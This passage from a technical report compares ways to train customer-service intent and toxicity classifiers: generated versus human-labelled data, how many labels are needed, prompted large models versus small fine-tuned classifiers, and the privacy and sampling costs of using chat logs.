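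A classifier can do poorly on rare intents if their training questions are generated while those for the other intents are written by people. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested this with two intents. The average F1 on the two was 0.84 when all the training data were generated, but fell to 0.38 when the other intents had human data instead. The classifier probably learned to identify the two intents by the language model's style, so it rarely recognised them in messages from real users, who don't write that way. A shop that wants generated cancellation questions should probably generate some for every other intent too.

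Results elsewhere depend on the task. The review *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) describes a comparison on ten tasks in which real training data always did better than generated data. The difference was small when the labels left little room for opinion and much larger when they were subjective. Showing the generator a few real examples improved its output. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found differences of at most 2% between generated and human data in additional tests with Gemma and Qwen as generators. Neither comparison tested transfer from a benchmark to the users of a live system.

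### How many labelled user questions are enough?

A random sample of customers' messages has the right wording and the right proportion of each intent, and the staff's labels follow the shop's own rules. The shop still has to work out how many messages it needs.

*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) measures how many labelled examples a small fine-tuned model needs to outperform a general model prompted without any. On four datasets with 4 to 14 classes, including the intent benchmark SNIPS, the small model needed 30 to 40 examples in total. On four yes-or-no tasks, it needed 350 to 4,250. When the general model's prompt also included labelled examples, the small model needed 50 to 300 on the multi-class datasets and 375 to 9,000 on the yes-or-no tasks.

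Those are averages over many training runs. The small model typically needed two to three times as many labels to beat the general models even in an unlucky run. The general models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, are well behind current ones, so the number of labels needed is probably higher today.

Tasks with many intents also need more labels. On BANKING77, BERT reached 68.3% with 385 labelled questions and 88.9% with 2,310. The best of the 41 prompted models that Ganesh and colleagues tested reached 70.8%, so BERT would have needed between 385 and 2,310 labelled questions to match it, and probably close to 385.

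In all these comparisons, the training and test data came from the same benchmark. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, measured a learning curve for sorting one person's real email by type, with a test set of 135 emails. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three models trained on the same labels: a logistic regression on words and pieces of words, and two fine-tuned small language models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

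| Labelled emails | Logistic regression | 0.8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| 50 | 68.1 | 49.3 | – |
| 100 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 70.4 | – |
| 300 | 73.3 | 77.8 | – |
| 400 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| 587 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 76.7 |

Always choosing the most common type would have scored 58.5%. With 50 labels, the logistic regression scored well above that, while the two language models, which had no labels, scored below it. The logistic regression's accuracy hardly changed after 200 labels. The differences between the three models from 100 labels on are too small to be reliable, because the 95% interval for a test of this size is about 15 points wide.

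On three yes-or-no questions about the same emails, such as whether a message needs a reply, the logistic regression's average accuracy kept rising instead of flattening, from 86.5% with 50 labels to 93.1% with 587. When classifying emails by type, the logistic regression never predicted two rare types, offers and spam, which had only seven and eight examples in the training emails.

Lucca suggests at least 15 examples of each class before fine-tuning again. If 5% of the shop's messages are cancellations, the shop would need to label about 300 random messages to find 15 cancellations.

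Labelled user questions can also help without training. *REIC* (2025) describes a customer-service system that looks up labelled examples related to a new message and gives both to a language model. On real customer-service data, this was more accurate than fine-tuning, prompting without examples, or prompting with a few fixed examples. Adding a new intent requires only new examples, not retraining.

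### Prompted models and fine-tuned classifiers

A general language model that is given only a list of intents has no training questions from which to learn a benchmark's patterns, so it should lose less performance than a fine-tuned classifier when the source of the questions changes. Arora, Jain and Merugu's results on shopping questions support this, since the fine-tuned encoder lost more F1 on the forum's questions than Claude 3 Haiku did.

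On ToxicChat, OpenAI's models scored between 75.9 and 81.3 when given a written policy. This was better than LR-GUARD did after training on other datasets (about 70), but worse than it did after training on ToxicChat (83.7). Some of the difference may come from model size, since the smallest of OpenAI's open models has about 20 billion parameters and LR-GUARD has 8 billion. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its policy-based models.

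Other comparisons favour the small classifier. On the trip planner's real messages, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained only on generated dialogues, had an F1 of 0.788. GPT-4.1 had 0.642, even though its prompt defined every intent and gave an example of each. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found that a logistic regression trained only on generated text did about as well as the open language models tested, or better, on every task except sentiment. A small classifier's training data are paid for once, whereas a prompted model costs money for every message.

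A small model trained on public intent data can also be used with any list of classes. In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) trained such a model on CLINC150, BANKING77 and several other collections. On 900 new cases, mostly support tickets, it made the right decision in 53.6%, compared with 57.0% to 60.3% for six current models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Half of the tickets had no correct queue among the options, so a program that always answered "none of these" would have scored 50%. When there was a correct queue, Marín's model chose it only about a quarter of the time. Training on well-known intent benchmarks evidently did little to prepare it for these tickets. The model was faster than the hosted models, taking 42 milliseconds per ticket on an ordinary processor compared with their 0.8 to 2.3 seconds.

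OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends prompted models when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, or when label quality matters more than speed. For its own services, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select content for its slower model to process.

### The cost of using logs

Customers' messages contain names, addresses and order numbers. Lin and colleagues replaced personal details with placeholders and labelled the prompts themselves instead of sending them to crowd workers. The users had agreed to data collection when they used the demo. A classifier can also leak its training data. Lucca did not release the fine-tuned models because they might have memorised parts of the emails.

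Labelling takes a lot of work, especially for rare classes. If 7% of prompts are toxic, finding 100 toxic ones means labelling about 1,400 random prompts. The moderation tool saved Lin and colleagues about 60% of the labelling work, but it also created the blind spot described above.

A log contains only messages from people who already use the system. ToxicChat covers the users of one demo over one fortnight, and Lin and colleagues removed prompts that were shorter than three words or not in English. *ShareChat* (2025) compares three collections of chatbot conversations using the same moderation tool, which flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, 3.1% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.1% in WildChat. The proportion of toxic messages could therefore roughly double or halve when a filter tuned on one collection is applied to another.

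A company launching a new product has no log of user questions, and one entering a new country has a log only from customers elsewhere. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues give the example of an American travel company that opens a trip planner in India. At first, such companies may have to rely on generated questions or a prompted model. Even an established chatbot's log leaves out people who gave up on it, and those who stayed may have learned to phrase their questions in ways that work.
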